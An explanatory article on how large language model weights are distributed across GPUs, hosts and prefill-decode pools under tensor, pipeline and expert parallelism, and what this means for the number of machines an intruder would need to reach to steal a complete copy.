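# Which machines hold a language model's weights when serving is split across GPUs, hosts and prefill-decode pools

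## What does it mean for a machine to hold a model's weights?

A large language model is a program that continues a text, one fragment at a time. Its abilities come from its weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the continuations are good. The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Companies that offer such models to the public run them on GPUs, processors built to do many multiplications at once. One GPU often has too little memory to hold the model and is far too slow to serve all the customers, so operators split a model across several GPUs and run many copies. Often they also use one group of machines to process prompts and another to generate the answers.

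The weights are worth stealing because a thief needs little else to use the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two other requirements. The first is computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. The second is the architecture, the plan of how the model's layers fit together, which a thief might be able to infer from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds that stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make the model.

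Serving a language model across many machines suggests two claims about security. The first is that spreading the model over more machines gives an intruder more places to find weights. The second is that splitting the model makes it harder to steal, since no single machine has all of it. Both can be true of the same data centre, because the first concerns machines that hold any of the weights and the second concerns machines that hold all of them.

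### From prompt to output

vLLM is an open-source program for serving language models, and vLLM's *Architecture Overview* sets out which process does what. A prompt arrives over the web at an API server. This process cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with an integer. It hands the integers to a second process, the engine core, which decides which customers' requests run at each moment. The engine core then gives the work to the workers. A worker is the process that drives one GPU (in some systems a few) and runs its part of the model. The server on which all these processes run, with its own operating system and usually several GPUs, is a host.

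Each worker loaded its weights when the service started, before the prompt arrived. A shard is the part of the weights on one GPU. An instance is a group of workers that together hold one complete model and can therefore answer requests.

The instance first processes the whole prompt, a phase called prefill. Every token becomes a list of numbers, and each layer of the model multiplies these lists by its weights and passes the results to the next layer. The intermediate values are called activations. Inside each layer, a step called attention computes two lists for every token, a key and a value, which let later tokens draw on earlier ones. The workers store the keys and values in the KV cache so that they do not have to compute them again. At the end of prefill, the model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one.

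The next phase, decode, generates the rest of the answer one token at a time. The workers run each new token through all the layers, use the KV cache for the earlier tokens, and pick the next token. In the simplest case, a prompt of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 200 takes one prefill pass and 199 decode passes. The serving software turns the chosen tokens back into text, and the API server streams it to the customer.

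Every one of those 200 passes needs the weights, so they stay in GPU memory for as long as an instance is in service. Some models use only a fraction of the weights for any one token, but the fraction changes from token to token, so the operator keeps all of them loaded. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the GPU, which is needed because producing a single token can mean moving the model's parameters and the KV cache through the processor. Host memory is the ordinary memory attached to the server's main processor. It serves the operating system and every process on the machine, and weights commonly pass through it on their way from disk to GPU.

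The same GPU holds weights, activations and the KV cache. The weights are the same for every customer and stay fixed until the operator changes the model. Activations are specific to one input and last a fraction of a second. The KV cache is specific to one conversation and can outlive the request. An intruder who copies all the weights has the model, but would learn only something about one customer's text from a KV cache.

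### Why encryption stops short of the computation

Operators can encrypt weights on disk and encrypt them again while they cross a network. Neither measure helps at the moment of use. The basic operation in each layer is a matrix multiplication, in which each output is a sum of weights times inputs:

y_i = W_i1·x_1 + W_i2·x_2 + … + W_in·x_n

If a row has two weights, 2 and −1, and the activations are 3 and 4, the output is 2·3 − 1·4 = 2. An ordinary cipher replaces the weights with random-looking bits that have no arithmetic relation to 2 and −1. A GPU that multiplied those bits by 3 and 4 would pass a meaningless number to the next layer, so it needs the unencrypted weights to run the model.

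Homomorphic encryption is an exception in principle, because its ciphers allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers that gives the right answer once decrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not yet mature enough for the scale and speed needed to serve a model, so they treat full decryption as a condition of running one.

Proposals for stronger protection still leave weights unencrypted during computation. In 2024 OpenAI called for hardware that would keep weights encrypted until they reach the GPU, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. A thief could then no longer get readable weights from the disk, the network or perhaps host memory, but could still find them on the GPU. Confidential computing runs code in hardware-isolated memory that the host's operator cannot read, which limits who can see the decrypted weights. The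 computation inside still uses unencrypted data and weights, as Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) explains.

### Plaintext weight holders

A plaintext weight holder is a process, GPU or host whose memory contains unencrypted weights, in whole or in part.

The words "in part" in the definition mean that a GPU with one-eighth of a model counts as a holder. A holder therefore has something a thief would want, but not necessarily enough to run the model. A storage server that has only the encrypted file, without the key, is not a holder. Neither is a process that only handles requests. When vLLM runs one model on four GPUs, it starts six processes: an API server, an engine core and four workers. Only the workers load weights. The API server has every prompt and answer in readable form, so it matters a great deal for customers' privacy, but an intruder who copied all its memory would get none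 of the model.

A count of holders also needs a unit. Those four workers drive four GPUs in one host, so there are four holders if we count GPUs and one if we count hosts.

### Three counts that people confuse

When someone says that a model is "on" sixty-four GPUs, the statement could bear on any of three quantities.

- **Holders:** how many devices or processes have any of the weights in readable form.
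- **Complete copies:** how many times over the whole model is present.
- **The smallest complete set:** the fewest hosts whose shards together make up the whole model, and so the fewest that an intruder must reach to assemble one copy.

The table gives these for five arrangements, with one worker per GPU. The shares are approximate because engineers do not split every part of a model equally.

| Arrangement | GPUs with weights | Complete copies | Smallest complete set | Share on one GPU | Share in one host |
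|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU in one host | 1 | 1 | 1 host | all | all |
| One model split over eight GPUs in one host | 8 | 1 | 1 host | 1/8 | all |
| Eight GPUs in one host, two GPUs to each copy | 8 | 4 | 1 host | 1/2 | all |
| Eight hosts, each with a complete copy on its eight GPUs | 64 | 8 | 1 host | 1/8 | all |
| One model split over sixteen GPUs in two hosts | 16 | 1 | 2 hosts | 1/16 | 1/2 |

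Going from one GPU to eight in the same host multiplies the number of GPUs holding weights by eight, but changes nothing else for an intruder with host-level access, because that host still holds the only copy in full. Adding seven more such hosts multiplies both the GPUs holding weights and the copies by eight, and any one host still has all the weights. Only in the last arrangement would an intruder need to reach a second machine to get a complete copy.

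The two less obvious rows come from vLLM's examples. In the first, eight GPUs run four copies of a model, each on two GPUs. vLLM starts seventeen processes, eight of which hold weights. If the GPUs share a host, the three counts are eight, four and one. The second example is a model of 405 billion parameters, with about 810 gigabytes of weights, on sixteen GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Each GPU holds about 50 gigabytes of the weights. With eight GPUs per host, a common size, the model needs two hosts, because the GPUs in one host have only 640 gigabytes of memory in total, too little for the weights alone. The operator split the model to fit it in memory, and any security benefit is a by-product.

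The number of complete copies matters even when the smallest complete set stays at one host, because each copy gives an intruder another chance to steal the model. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of taking over any given host in a year, independently of the others. With one complete copy in one host, the chance of losing the model is 1%. With eight such hosts, it is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. Real hosts are far from independent. They run the same software and often accept the same administrators' credentials, so a flaw that lets an intruder into one may let them into all eight. If the hosts were always compromised together, the seven extra copies would add nothing to the 1%. The risk for a given data centre lies somewhere between these figures, and the number of GPUs isn't enough to determine it.

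Published advice on protecting weights is mostly about copies and the systems that store them. At the second of its five security levels, RAND recommends that developers centralise all copies of the weights on a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems, and warns that less secure extra copies can undo otherwise comprehensive protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also treat weights as something a company can centralise on secured servers, unlike know-how, which people carry in their heads and share in conversation. This approach is reasonable for the master file but fits less well with a popular model in service, whose weights must be readable wherever the computation takes place. RAND's strictest level allows for this by storing weights on a network cut off from the outside world "except for production use". Centralising a serving fleet's weights can therefore mean,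 at most, guarding a boundary around many hosts that each hold readable weights.

### How much an intruder can read

The counts describe where the weights are. What an intruder gets also depends on which of three levels of access the intruder has.

An intruder may exploit a flaw in a single program and read that process's memory. If the process is the API server, the intruder gets prompts and answers. If it is a worker, the intruder can get that worker's shard of the weights, along with the KV cache and activations of the requests it is running. A flaw that leaks only pieces of the worker's host memory may miss weights that sit only on the GPU. But if the flaw lets the intruder run code inside the worker, that code can copy the GPU's memory out, because the worker has legitimate control of its GPU. Guo and Tomlinson add that an attack may not need access to a live worker. If nobody clears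 a GPU's memory after a job, the next customer on the same hardware may be able to read what is left.

On an ordinary server, the operating system can read the memory of every process and controls the drivers of every GPU. An intruder who controls the operating system can therefore get every shard on the host, even with the eightfold split in the second row of the table, which limited a process-level intruder to one-eighth of the model. Intruders can gain this control by breaking out of a container or virtual machine, the software enclosures that separate workloads on shared hardware. A dishonest administrator may already have it. Intruders can also come in through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on most servers' motherboards that lets staff restart and repair the machine remotely. It works independently of the operating system, and Guo and Tomlinson cite known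 weaknesses that let an attacker move from it into the host. They also note that tampered firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system.

Someone with physical access to a machine doesn't need a software flaw to read its memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention cold-boot attacks, in which the attacker cuts the power and reads the memory chips before their contents fade. Host memory usually comes in removable modules, whereas a GPU's high-bandwidth memory shares a package with the processor and is harder to reach, so physical access does not automatically expose every shard. It also exposes only the machines the person can reach, but it bypasses protections that assume an attacker on the network.

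A defence against one level may not work against another. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the company's design for confidential virtual machines stops a host administrator from reading a customer's memory, but does not protect against vulnerable inference code or physical attack. RAND similarly argues that spending money on keeping out unauthorised code does not make up for a gap in physical security.

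When the 405-billion-parameter model is split across two hosts, an intruder in one worker process has access to about 50 gigabytes, a sixteenth of the weights. An intruder who controls that host's operating system has access to about 405 gigabytes, or half. To get the other half, the intruder must break into the second host separately or reach it from the first. The two hosts communicate constantly because neither can produce a token alone.

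## What does each GPU and host hold when a model is split?

An operator can split a model in several ways, so two GPUs with equal amounts of weights can hold different kinds of pieces. One may hold a slice of every layer, while another holds a few complete layers. The method also determines whose activations pass through each GPU.

### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits each large weight matrix across GPUs, which combine their partial results at every layer. vLLM's serving code includes the tensor-parallel algorithm from *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019), according to vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling*. Shoeybi and colleagues developed it to train models too large for one GPU's memory, drawing on ideas from an earlier system, Mesh-TensorFlow. They split their largest model, with 8.3 billion parameters, eight ways.

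Each layer of a language model has two main parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block is the simpler one. It consists of two matrix multiplications with a function between them:

Y = f(XA)B

Here X is the hidden state, a matrix passed from one layer to the next, in which each row of numbers represents one token. A and B are weight matrices. The function f changes each number separately, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero.

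To share this work between p GPUs, the software cuts A into groups of columns, A_1 to A_p, and B into matching groups of rows, B_1 to B_p. Each column of A produces one number per token, and f treats each number separately, so GPU i can compute f(XA_i) from X and its own columns alone. Those numbers are exactly the ones that the rows in B_i multiply. The full output is therefore a sum with one term per GPU:

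Y = f(XA_1)B_1 + f(XA_2)B_2 + … + f(XA_p)B_p

GPU i computes f(XA_i)B_i. The GPUs then perform an all-reduce, an operation that sums their partial results and gives every GPU the total.

For example, suppose two GPUs process one token with X = (1, 2), and f replaces negative numbers with zero. GPU 1 has the column (3, −1) of A and the row (2, 5) of B. It computes 1·3 + 2·(−1) = 1, which f leaves unchanged, and multiplies its row by 1 to get (2, 5). GPU 2 has the column (1, 1) and the row (4, −1). It computes 1·1 + 2·1 = 3, which f also leaves unchanged, and multiplies its row by 3 to get (12, −3). The all-reduce adds these results, so both GPUs have (14, 2), the same answer a single GPU with all the weights would get.

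Cutting A by rows would also be possible, but the GPUs would then need an extra exchange in the middle of the block. GPU 1 would compute (3, 1) and GPU 2 (−2, 2), which add up to the correct XA, (1, 3). The GPUs would have to add these results before applying f, because applying f first would give a total of (3, 3), which is wrong. Shoeybi and colleagues chose columns for A and rows for B to avoid this exchange.

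Attention divides in much the same way. An attention block consists of several heads. Each head has its own weights for computing a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares a token's query with the earlier tokens' keys and uses the result to form a weighted average of their values. The heads do not need one another's results until the end of the block, so each GPU can take a group of heads, which amounts to cutting the query, key and value matrices by columns. If Z_i is the output of the heads on GPU i, and O_i the matching rows of the block's final matrix, the output is again a sum:

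Z_1·O_1 + Z_2·O_2 + … + Z_p·O_p

A second all-reduce adds these terms. With one all-reduce for each block, a model with 80 layers needs about 160 of them per pass.

These cuts divide the weights but not the hidden state. Every GPU starts each block with all of X and has all of the output after the all-reduce. In vLLM's code, the layer that multiplies by B performs the all-reduce by default, which gives every GPU the complete result. Only the values between two all-reduces are partial, because each GPU has just its own columns of f(XA) and usually the keys and values for just its own heads. An intruder in one of eight workers would therefore get about an eighth of the large matrices, but the complete hidden state of every request that the instance processes. Tensor parallelism may limit what the intruder learns about the model, but it does much less to protect customers' prompts.

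### Weights that every GPU holds in full

Some sets of weights are too small to be worth splitting. Before each block, a normalisation step rescales the hidden state, using one or two weights for each number in it. Shoeybi and colleagues put a copy of these weights on every GPU, because repeating the calculation on each one was faster than doing it once and sending out the result. A model with 70 billion parameters typically has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each token's hidden state. With two normalisation steps per layer and one weight per number, it has about 1.3 million normalisation weights, which take up 2.6 megabytes in 16-bit form, a tiny fraction of the model.

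Mixture-of-experts models replace most feed-forward blocks with sets of smaller blocks, called experts, and use a router to choose a few experts for each token. The router is a small matrix, and serving programs usually keep a full copy on every GPU.

In many models, several query heads share one key-value head, which keeps the KV cache small. Qwen3.5, the example in SemiAnalysis' *KV head replication*, has 32 query heads but only two key-value heads. On eight GPUs, each GPU gets four query heads, but two key-value heads can't be divided among eight GPUs without splitting a head. Each key-value head is therefore copied onto four of the GPUs, and each GPU holds only one.

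vLLM applies the same rule whenever GPUs outnumber key-value heads, and it gives the copies to neighbouring GPUs. This affects what an intruder finds in a host. Suppose a model with eight key-value heads runs on sixteen GPUs in two hosts, numbered so that the first eight are in one host. There are two copies of each head, but both are in the same host, so each host still has only four of the eight. The duplication adds holders of those weights without making either host's set complete.

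Models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which compress the keys and values of all heads into one short list per token, leave more data on every GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Parallelism in TensorRT LLM*, a guide to the company's own serving software, one of DeepSeek-R1's attention matrices stays whole under tensor parallelism. The compressed KV cache has no separate heads to divide, so SGLang, another open-source serving program, would duplicate it across all eight GPUs. Operators often use a different layout for such models to avoid wasting this memory.

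### Whole layers, whole experts and copied attention

Pipeline parallelism places successive groups of layers on different GPUs. Each GPU holds all the weights for its own layers and none for the others. It runs the hidden state through its layers and sends the result to the next GPU. Tensor parallelism across hosts needs a fast network. According to vLLM, the common practice is to use tensor parallelism among the GPUs in each host and pipeline parallelism between hosts.

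Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs and sends tokens to them. In an AWS example with 32 experts and eight devices, expert parallelism gives each device four complete experts, whereas tensor parallelism would give each device a slice of every expert.

Operators must decide separately how to distribute the attention weights. According to vLLM's *Expert Parallel Deployment*, expert parallelism without tensor parallelism puts a full copy of the attention weights on every GPU. If eight GPUs are arranged in four groups of two, each GPU holds half of the attention weights and an eighth of the experts. Both arrangements use data-parallel attention, in which each group (a single GPU in the first case) handles different requests with its own scheduler and KV cache. No group stores another group's keys and values, which saves the memory that tensor parallelism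 would waste on DeepSeek's models.

The data-parallel setting in a configuration file doesn't always give the number of full model copies. Plain data parallelism gives each group of GPUs a complete copy, so eight GPUs in four groups of two hold four copies. With data-parallel attention and the same grouping, a mixture-of-experts model has four copies of the attention weights but only one set of experts, shared by all eight GPUs. There is still only one set without expert parallelism, because the program then splits each expert across the GPUs, according to vLLM's *Data Parallel Deployment*.

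Expert parallelism does not require full copies of the attention weights either. AWS describes an alternative for a model with 64 query heads on 64 devices. The standard layout divides the devices into eight groups of eight and puts eight query heads on each device, so there are eight copies of every query head. The alternative puts one query head on each device, which removes the duplicates but requires more communication. It still keeps eight copies of the key-value weights.

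These layouts also change which activations reach a GPU. According to NVIDIA, each GPU receives all tokens with tensor parallelism, but only those for its own experts with expert parallelism. Whether expert parallelism limits the tokens this way depends on how the software moves them. vLLM's default method uses an all-gather, which gives every GPU the data from all the others, so each GPU receives the hidden states of all tokens, including those its experts will not process. Specialised methods send each GPU only the tokens that the router directs to it. Knowing only that a service uses expert parallelism is therefore not enough to tell how many customers' activations reach a given machine.

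The table compares layouts of one mixture-of-experts model on two hosts with eight GPUs each. In the last row, each host holds one complete copy of the model. The shares leave out small replicated weights and assume no spare copies of experts.

| Layout | Weights on one GPU | Weights in one host | Activations that reach one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism over all sixteen GPUs | 1/16 of every large matrix | half of every large matrix | complete hidden state of every request, at every layer |
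| Tensor parallelism in each host, pipeline between hosts | 1/8 of every large matrix in half the layers | half the layers, complete | complete hidden state of every request, in half the layers |
| Pipeline parallelism over all sixteen GPUs | 1/16 of the layers, complete | half the layers, complete | complete hidden state of every request, in its own layers |
| Expert parallelism with data-parallel attention | all attention weights, 1/16 of the experts | all attention weights, half the experts | its own requests in attention; tokens for its experts, or all tokens with an all-gather |
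| Data-parallel attention, with tensor parallelism for the experts | all attention weights, 1/16 of every expert | all attention weights, half of every expert | its own requests in attention; all requests in the expert layers |
| One copy per host, with tensor parallelism inside | 1/8 of every large matrix | everything | complete hidden state of its own host's requests |

One host holds the whole model only in the last row. In the two rows with data-parallel attention, an intruder needs both hosts to get all the experts but can take all the attention weights from any single GPU.

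Expert layouts can also change while the service runs, in which case a count of holders is accurate only for the moment it is made. Operators add spare copies of heavily used experts; vLLM's developers recommend 32 for large deployments. If the operator turns on the load balancer, it moves experts between GPUs, by default every 3,000 steps. An intruder who stayed in one worker could then collect more experts over time than its GPU holds at once. *Elastic Expert Parallelism in vLLM* (Alroy, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to add GPUs without restarting. Existing GPUs send each new one the attention, normalisation and embedding weights, and the load balancer then assigns it experts.

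### Seventy billion parameters on one host, two hosts and a rack

The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB in 16-bit form, at two bytes per parameter. With tensor parallelism over eight GPUs in one host, each GPU holds about 17.5 GB of them. Two 80 GB GPUs could barely hold the weights, so using eight mostly adds speed and room for the KV cache.

An intruder in one worker gets about 17.5 GB of weights, but the host's administrator can reach all 140 GB. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that on a machine without confidential computing, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) can also reach all the weights, and the weights are unencrypted on the links between processors.

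If the same eight shards are on two hosts with four GPUs each, each GPU still holds 17.5 GB, but each host holds only 70 GB. With tensor parallelism, that 70 GB is half of every large matrix. With a pipeline between the hosts, it is 40 complete layers out of 80. An administrator of one host would need access to the other to get the rest of the weights from GPU memory, but could read them from the first host's disk if it had a complete model file.

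An operator has little reason to choose this arrangement for a model of this size. vLLM's developers advise adding hosts only when the model doesn't fit on one. Larger models can fit on one host if their weights are stored in fewer bits. Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov of Cloudflare, in *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*, put the weights of Kimi K2.5 at about 560 GB. Cloudflare serves this model, which has over a trillion parameters, so each parameter takes roughly half a byte on average. Eight 80 GB GPUs have 640 GB in total, which is enough for the weights but leaves little space for the KV cache. An intruder may therefore not need to reach a second host to get all the weights, even for a model of that size.

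NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 can have 72 GPUs in a single rack, arranged in 18 compute trays of four and connected by NVLink, the company's fast link between GPUs. NVIDIA's documentation defines a node as an operating system instance with at least one GPU, although it also describes computers joined by NVLink as effectively one massive accelerator with shared memory. In the similar GB300 system, each tray has its own system drive, main memory and baseboard management controller, according to NVIDIA's *Appendix B*. The GB200 rack therefore counts as 18 hosts.

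The eight shards of the 70-billion-parameter model would fill two trays, with 70 GB in each. The model might not need eight GPUs, though, because Asad and Grunseid report 183 GB of usable memory on a B200, a GPU of the same generation, so a single GPU could hold all 140 GB. Newer hardware can reduce the smallest number of GPUs that hold a complete model, as well as allow models to be spread more widely.

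Two trays in a rack are also less separate than two ordinary servers because their programs can share GPU memory over NVLink. A program on one tray allocates the memory and creates a handle, a reference that lets other programs find it. A program on another tray can then use the handle to map the memory and access it. The IMEX service, which runs in every tray's operating system, coordinates this. NVIDIA's description covers memory that a program has made shareable, so being in the same rack does not by itself give one tray access to all the weights on another.

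Whether a job can read memory on another node still depends on configuration. NVIDIA's *Slurm Workload Management* recommends starting IMEX separately for each job, so that one user's job cannot read the memory of another user's job on a different node. This helps when unrelated jobs share a rack, but it does less for two trays that serve the same model, because their workers belong to one job and need to exchange data.

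A large mixture-of-experts model can occupy the whole rack. Suppose it has 256 experts in each expert layer, and the operator adds 32 spare copies per layer. If these 288 experts are spread evenly over 72 GPUs, each GPU holds four and each tray holds 16. An intruder would need at least 16 of the 18 trays to collect all 256 experts in one layer, and perhaps all 18 to collect them for every layer if the spare copies are placed differently in different layers. But with data-parallel attention and no tensor parallelism, each tray would hold all the attention weights.

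### Processes that hold no weights

When vLLM runs a separate worker for each GPU, the workers hold the weights. The API servers, the engine cores and the coordinator that balances work between data-parallel groups hold none, but they often share a host with workers. In vLLM's example of a DeepSeek model on two hosts, all eight API servers run on the first host, which also has eight GPUs with weights. The other eight GPUs are on the second host, which has no API server. An intruder who took over an API server would be on one of the two machines that have weights.

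An operator can run the front end on a different host from the workers. For example, SGLang's gateway, which distributes requests among copies of a model, can start separately from the workers and connect to them over the network. On a host with no workers, the gateway's memory contains no weights.

Smaller deployments often have fewer boundaries between processes. In its simplest configuration, vLLM uses one GPU and a single worker to run the model, and the engine core runs inside the program that calls it. *vLLM V1 EngineCore & IPC Architecture*, an individual's guide to the code, describes a single-engine server with the API server in one process and both the scheduler and the model-running code in another. An intruder who exploited a flaw to run code in that scheduler would have direct access to the weights. If the worker had its own process, the intruder would first have to get into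 it from the scheduler's process.

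## Does separating prefill from decode add weight holders?

In the layouts described so far, the same workers process a prompt (prefill) and then generate the answer (decode). Many operators now give each phase its own machines. All the instances assigned to one phase form a pool, and each request's KV cache moves from the prefill pool to the decode pool. Both pools need the model's weights, but whether separation doubles the number of machines holding them depends on how many copies the operator was already running.

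### Why operators separate the phases

A GPU can multiply numbers much faster than it can read them from memory, so it works efficiently only if it uses each weight it reads for many tokens. During prefill, it can process all the tokens of a 1,000-token prompt together. During decode, each request contributes only one new token per pass, so the GPU reads the same weights but does far less computation with them.

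*Together with SGLang* (2025), a report from the SGLang developers published by the research organisation LMSYS, lists NVIDIA's H20 GPU as capable of 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second and of reading 4 trillion bytes per second. The H20 therefore needs about 74 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. For a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 on sixteen H20s, *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) estimates about 11 operations per byte for decode with 64 requests and roughly 1,000 for prefill. Memory bandwidth therefore limits decode, and computing speed limits prefill. Decode's ratio is especially low in this model because each token goes to only eight of the 256 experts in a layer, so with 64 tokens each expert gets two on average.

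*HAWK* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) profiled the step that computes queries, keys and values in a 70-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. That step used up to 93% of the GPU's matrix-multiplication capacity in prefill, but no more than 36% in decode.

When both phases share a GPU, a long prompt also stalls the answers that the GPU is already generating for other customers. The software can cut the prompt into chunks and process them between decode steps, but the chunks still interrupt decoding. According to NVIDIA's *Disaggregated Serving*, larger chunks make these interruptions longer but less frequent. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) gives another reason to separate the phases, which is specific to mixture-of-experts models. DeepEP, the library that sends tokens to experts, has one mode suited to prefill and another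 suited to decode, and a group of GPUs that uses data-parallel attention can't switch between them.

Three systems established the practice of separating prefill from decode. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) credits Splitwise, a 2024 Microsoft paper, with observing that the two phases suit different hardware. *DistServe* (2024) put the phases on separate GPUs and reported a cost per query up to 7.4 times lower while keeping delays within set limits. *SMARTGEN* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) credits Mooncake, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with running the phases on two fully separate clusters, and describes separation as widely adopted by 2026. Chen and colleagues explain that Cloudflare uses it for the large models it hosts.

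### Why each pool needs the whole model

Prefill produces keys and values for every layer. The keys and values for layer 40 depend on the hidden state from layer 39, which depends on layer 38, and so on down to the first, so the prefill pool can't compute them without the weights of the earlier layers.

The decode pool also needs every layer's weights, because each new token has to pass through the whole model. The KV cache only avoids reprocessing earlier tokens.

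Park and colleagues describe the standard arrangement as a replica of the model on both the prefill and decode sides, typically on separate servers. In the usual design, the prefill pool generates the first token of the answer, for which it needs the last layer's feed-forward block and the matrix that turns the final hidden state into token probabilities. Neither contributes to the KV cache, so in principle the prefill pool could omit them if the decode pool processed the last token of the prompt again. The saving would be small in a model with dozens of layers.

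The decode pool can hold more weights than the prefill pool because it may also hold a draft model. Many services speed up generation with this small model, which predicts several tokens ahead so that the main model can check them in a single pass. In one decode layout in LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), two hosts split the main model by layer, and only the host with the later layers holds the draft model.

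### Counting holders before and after

If a model fits on one host, that host can handle both prefill and decode with a single copy of the weights. Running the two phases on different hosts requires at least two hosts, each with a complete copy.

If the operator already has eight such hosts and assigns three to prefill and five to decode, each host keeps its complete copy of the weights, so there are still eight copies.

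Separation thus increases the size of the smallest possible deployment but doesn't necessarily add machines to a larger one. According to *DeepSeek V3.1*, a vLLM guide for Huawei's Atlas servers, a compressed version of the model fits on one server with sixteen accelerators, which can do both prefill and decode. To run the phases separately on the same type of server, vLLM recommends two prefill instances and one decode instance. The smallest recommended deployment therefore goes from one complete copy of the weights to three.

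In a larger fleet, separating prefill from decode can reduce the number of copies. LMSYS tested DeepSeek-V3 on twelve hosts with eight GPUs each. Without separation, each pair of hosts held one copy of the model, for a total of six. For the separated design, LMSYS tested each phase by itself, with prefill on four hosts and decode on nine. Running both together would take thirteen hosts, but an operator with twelve could run one prefill instance on four hosts and one decode instance on eight. All twelve hosts would still hold weights, but they would hold two complete copies instead of six.

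| Arrangement | Hosts with weights | Complete copies | Smallest complete set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One host does both phases | 1 | 1 | 1 host |
| One prefill host and one decode host | 2 | 2 | 1 host |
| Eight hosts, each doing both phases | 8 | 8 | 1 host |
| Three prefill hosts and five decode hosts | 8 | 8 | 1 host |
| Twelve hosts in pairs, each pair doing both phases | 12 | 6 | 2 hosts |
| Four-host prefill instance and eight-host decode instance | 12 | 2 | 4 hosts |

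The fall from six copies to two comes from spreading the experts over more GPUs, which an operator could also do without separating the phases. But separation makes the wider layout more practical, because each pool can use the DeepEP mode that suits it.

Among separated designs, the number of copies of the weights varies with the size of the instances. *ISER-MoE* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a GB300 rack with several combinations of instances. One had three eight-GPU prefill instances and a 16-GPU decode instance, and another had one eight-GPU prefill instance and a 32-GPU decode instance. Both used 40 GPUs, but the first held four complete copies of the weights and the second held two. Each tray has four GPUs, so the smallest set of trays holding a complete copy is two in both cases.

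Separation always adds software, but that software holds no weights. A router must pick a machine from each pool for every request, and the pools need a way to find each other and transfer the KV cache. Chen and colleagues describe the load balancer as relatively complex because it must also rewrite the decode server's responses to include information from the prefill server.

### When independent scaling changes the total

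Separate pools let an operator add prefill capacity without adding decode capacity, or the reverse. Separation can increase or reduce the total number of hosts. Suppose, for illustration, that traffic keeps 2.3 hosts busy with prefill and 4.4 with decode. If every host does both, the operator needs 6.7 hosts, which rounds up to seven. Separate pools need three and five, or eight in total, because each pool must be rounded up to a whole number of hosts. But if running both phases on the same hosts wastes a quarter of their capacity, the mixed fleet needs 6.7/0.75 = 8.9 hosts, or nine, and separation saves one.

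The rounding matters most for small services. To survive the failure of any one host, an operator needs at least two mixed hosts, or at least four hosts if the prefill and decode pools must each have a spare. NVIDIA says that with few simultaneous requests, a worker that does both phases often avoids the overhead of transfers and divided pools. It also warns that when KV cache memory in the decode pool is the bottleneck, adding prefill instances can reduce total capacity because it takes GPUs away from decode. An operator in that position would need more hosts to serve the same traffic.

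There is evidence that separating the phases can greatly reduce the number of machines a busy service needs. In LMSYS's tests, each decode host produced 5.2 times as many tokens as with the paired layout. The developers attribute this mainly to larger batches, since each GPU had fewer weights to store and more room for requests. The tests compared two complete designs, so the gain can't all be attributed to separation. After Cloudflare separated the phases in a live service, its 90th-percentile time per token fell from about 100 milliseconds to between 20 and 30, with the same number of GPUs and more requests. An operator content with the old speed might have needed fewer machines.

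The number of weight holders can also change from hour to hour. NVIDIA's software lets operators add and remove workers while a service runs, and can move GPUs between the pools automatically. A host that moves from prefill to decode still counts as one holder, but it has to load a different shard if the pools split the model differently.

### DeepSeek's layout in early 2025

DeepSeek published the layout it used in early 2025 for its V3 and R1 models, which have the same architecture. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's overview, including the figures, which *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) also gives.

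Each prefill instance had 32 GPUs, eight on each of four hosts. Every GPU held nine routed experts per layer, which the router chooses among, and one shared expert, which processes every token. The 32 GPUs therefore held 288 routed experts per layer. The model has only 256, so 32 were spare copies. Each decode instance had 144 GPUs on eighteen hosts, and every GPU held two routed experts per layer and the shared expert. This also makes 288 routed experts per layer, including 32 spare copies. In both kinds of instance, every GPU had its own copy of the attention weights.

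The share of the model in one host follows from the dimensions in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). An expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. The model has 61 layers, 58 of which have experts, so the routed experts contain:

58 × 256 × 44.04 million ≈ 654 billion parameters

The whole model has 671 billion parameters. Everything except the routed experts (attention, shared experts, the three layers without experts, and the matrices for reading and producing tokens) comes to about 17 billion. If every GPU has a copy of all this, a prefill GPU holds 9 × 58 × 44.04 million + 17 billion, or about 40 billion parameters. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table. The figures for hosts are upper limits, because a second copy of an expert in the same host adds no new parameters.

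| | Prefill instance | Decode instance |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 4 | 18 |
| GPUs | 32 | 144 |
| Routed experts per layer on one GPU | 9 of 256 | 2 of 256 |
| Routed experts per layer in one host | up to 72 of 256 | up to 16 of 256 |
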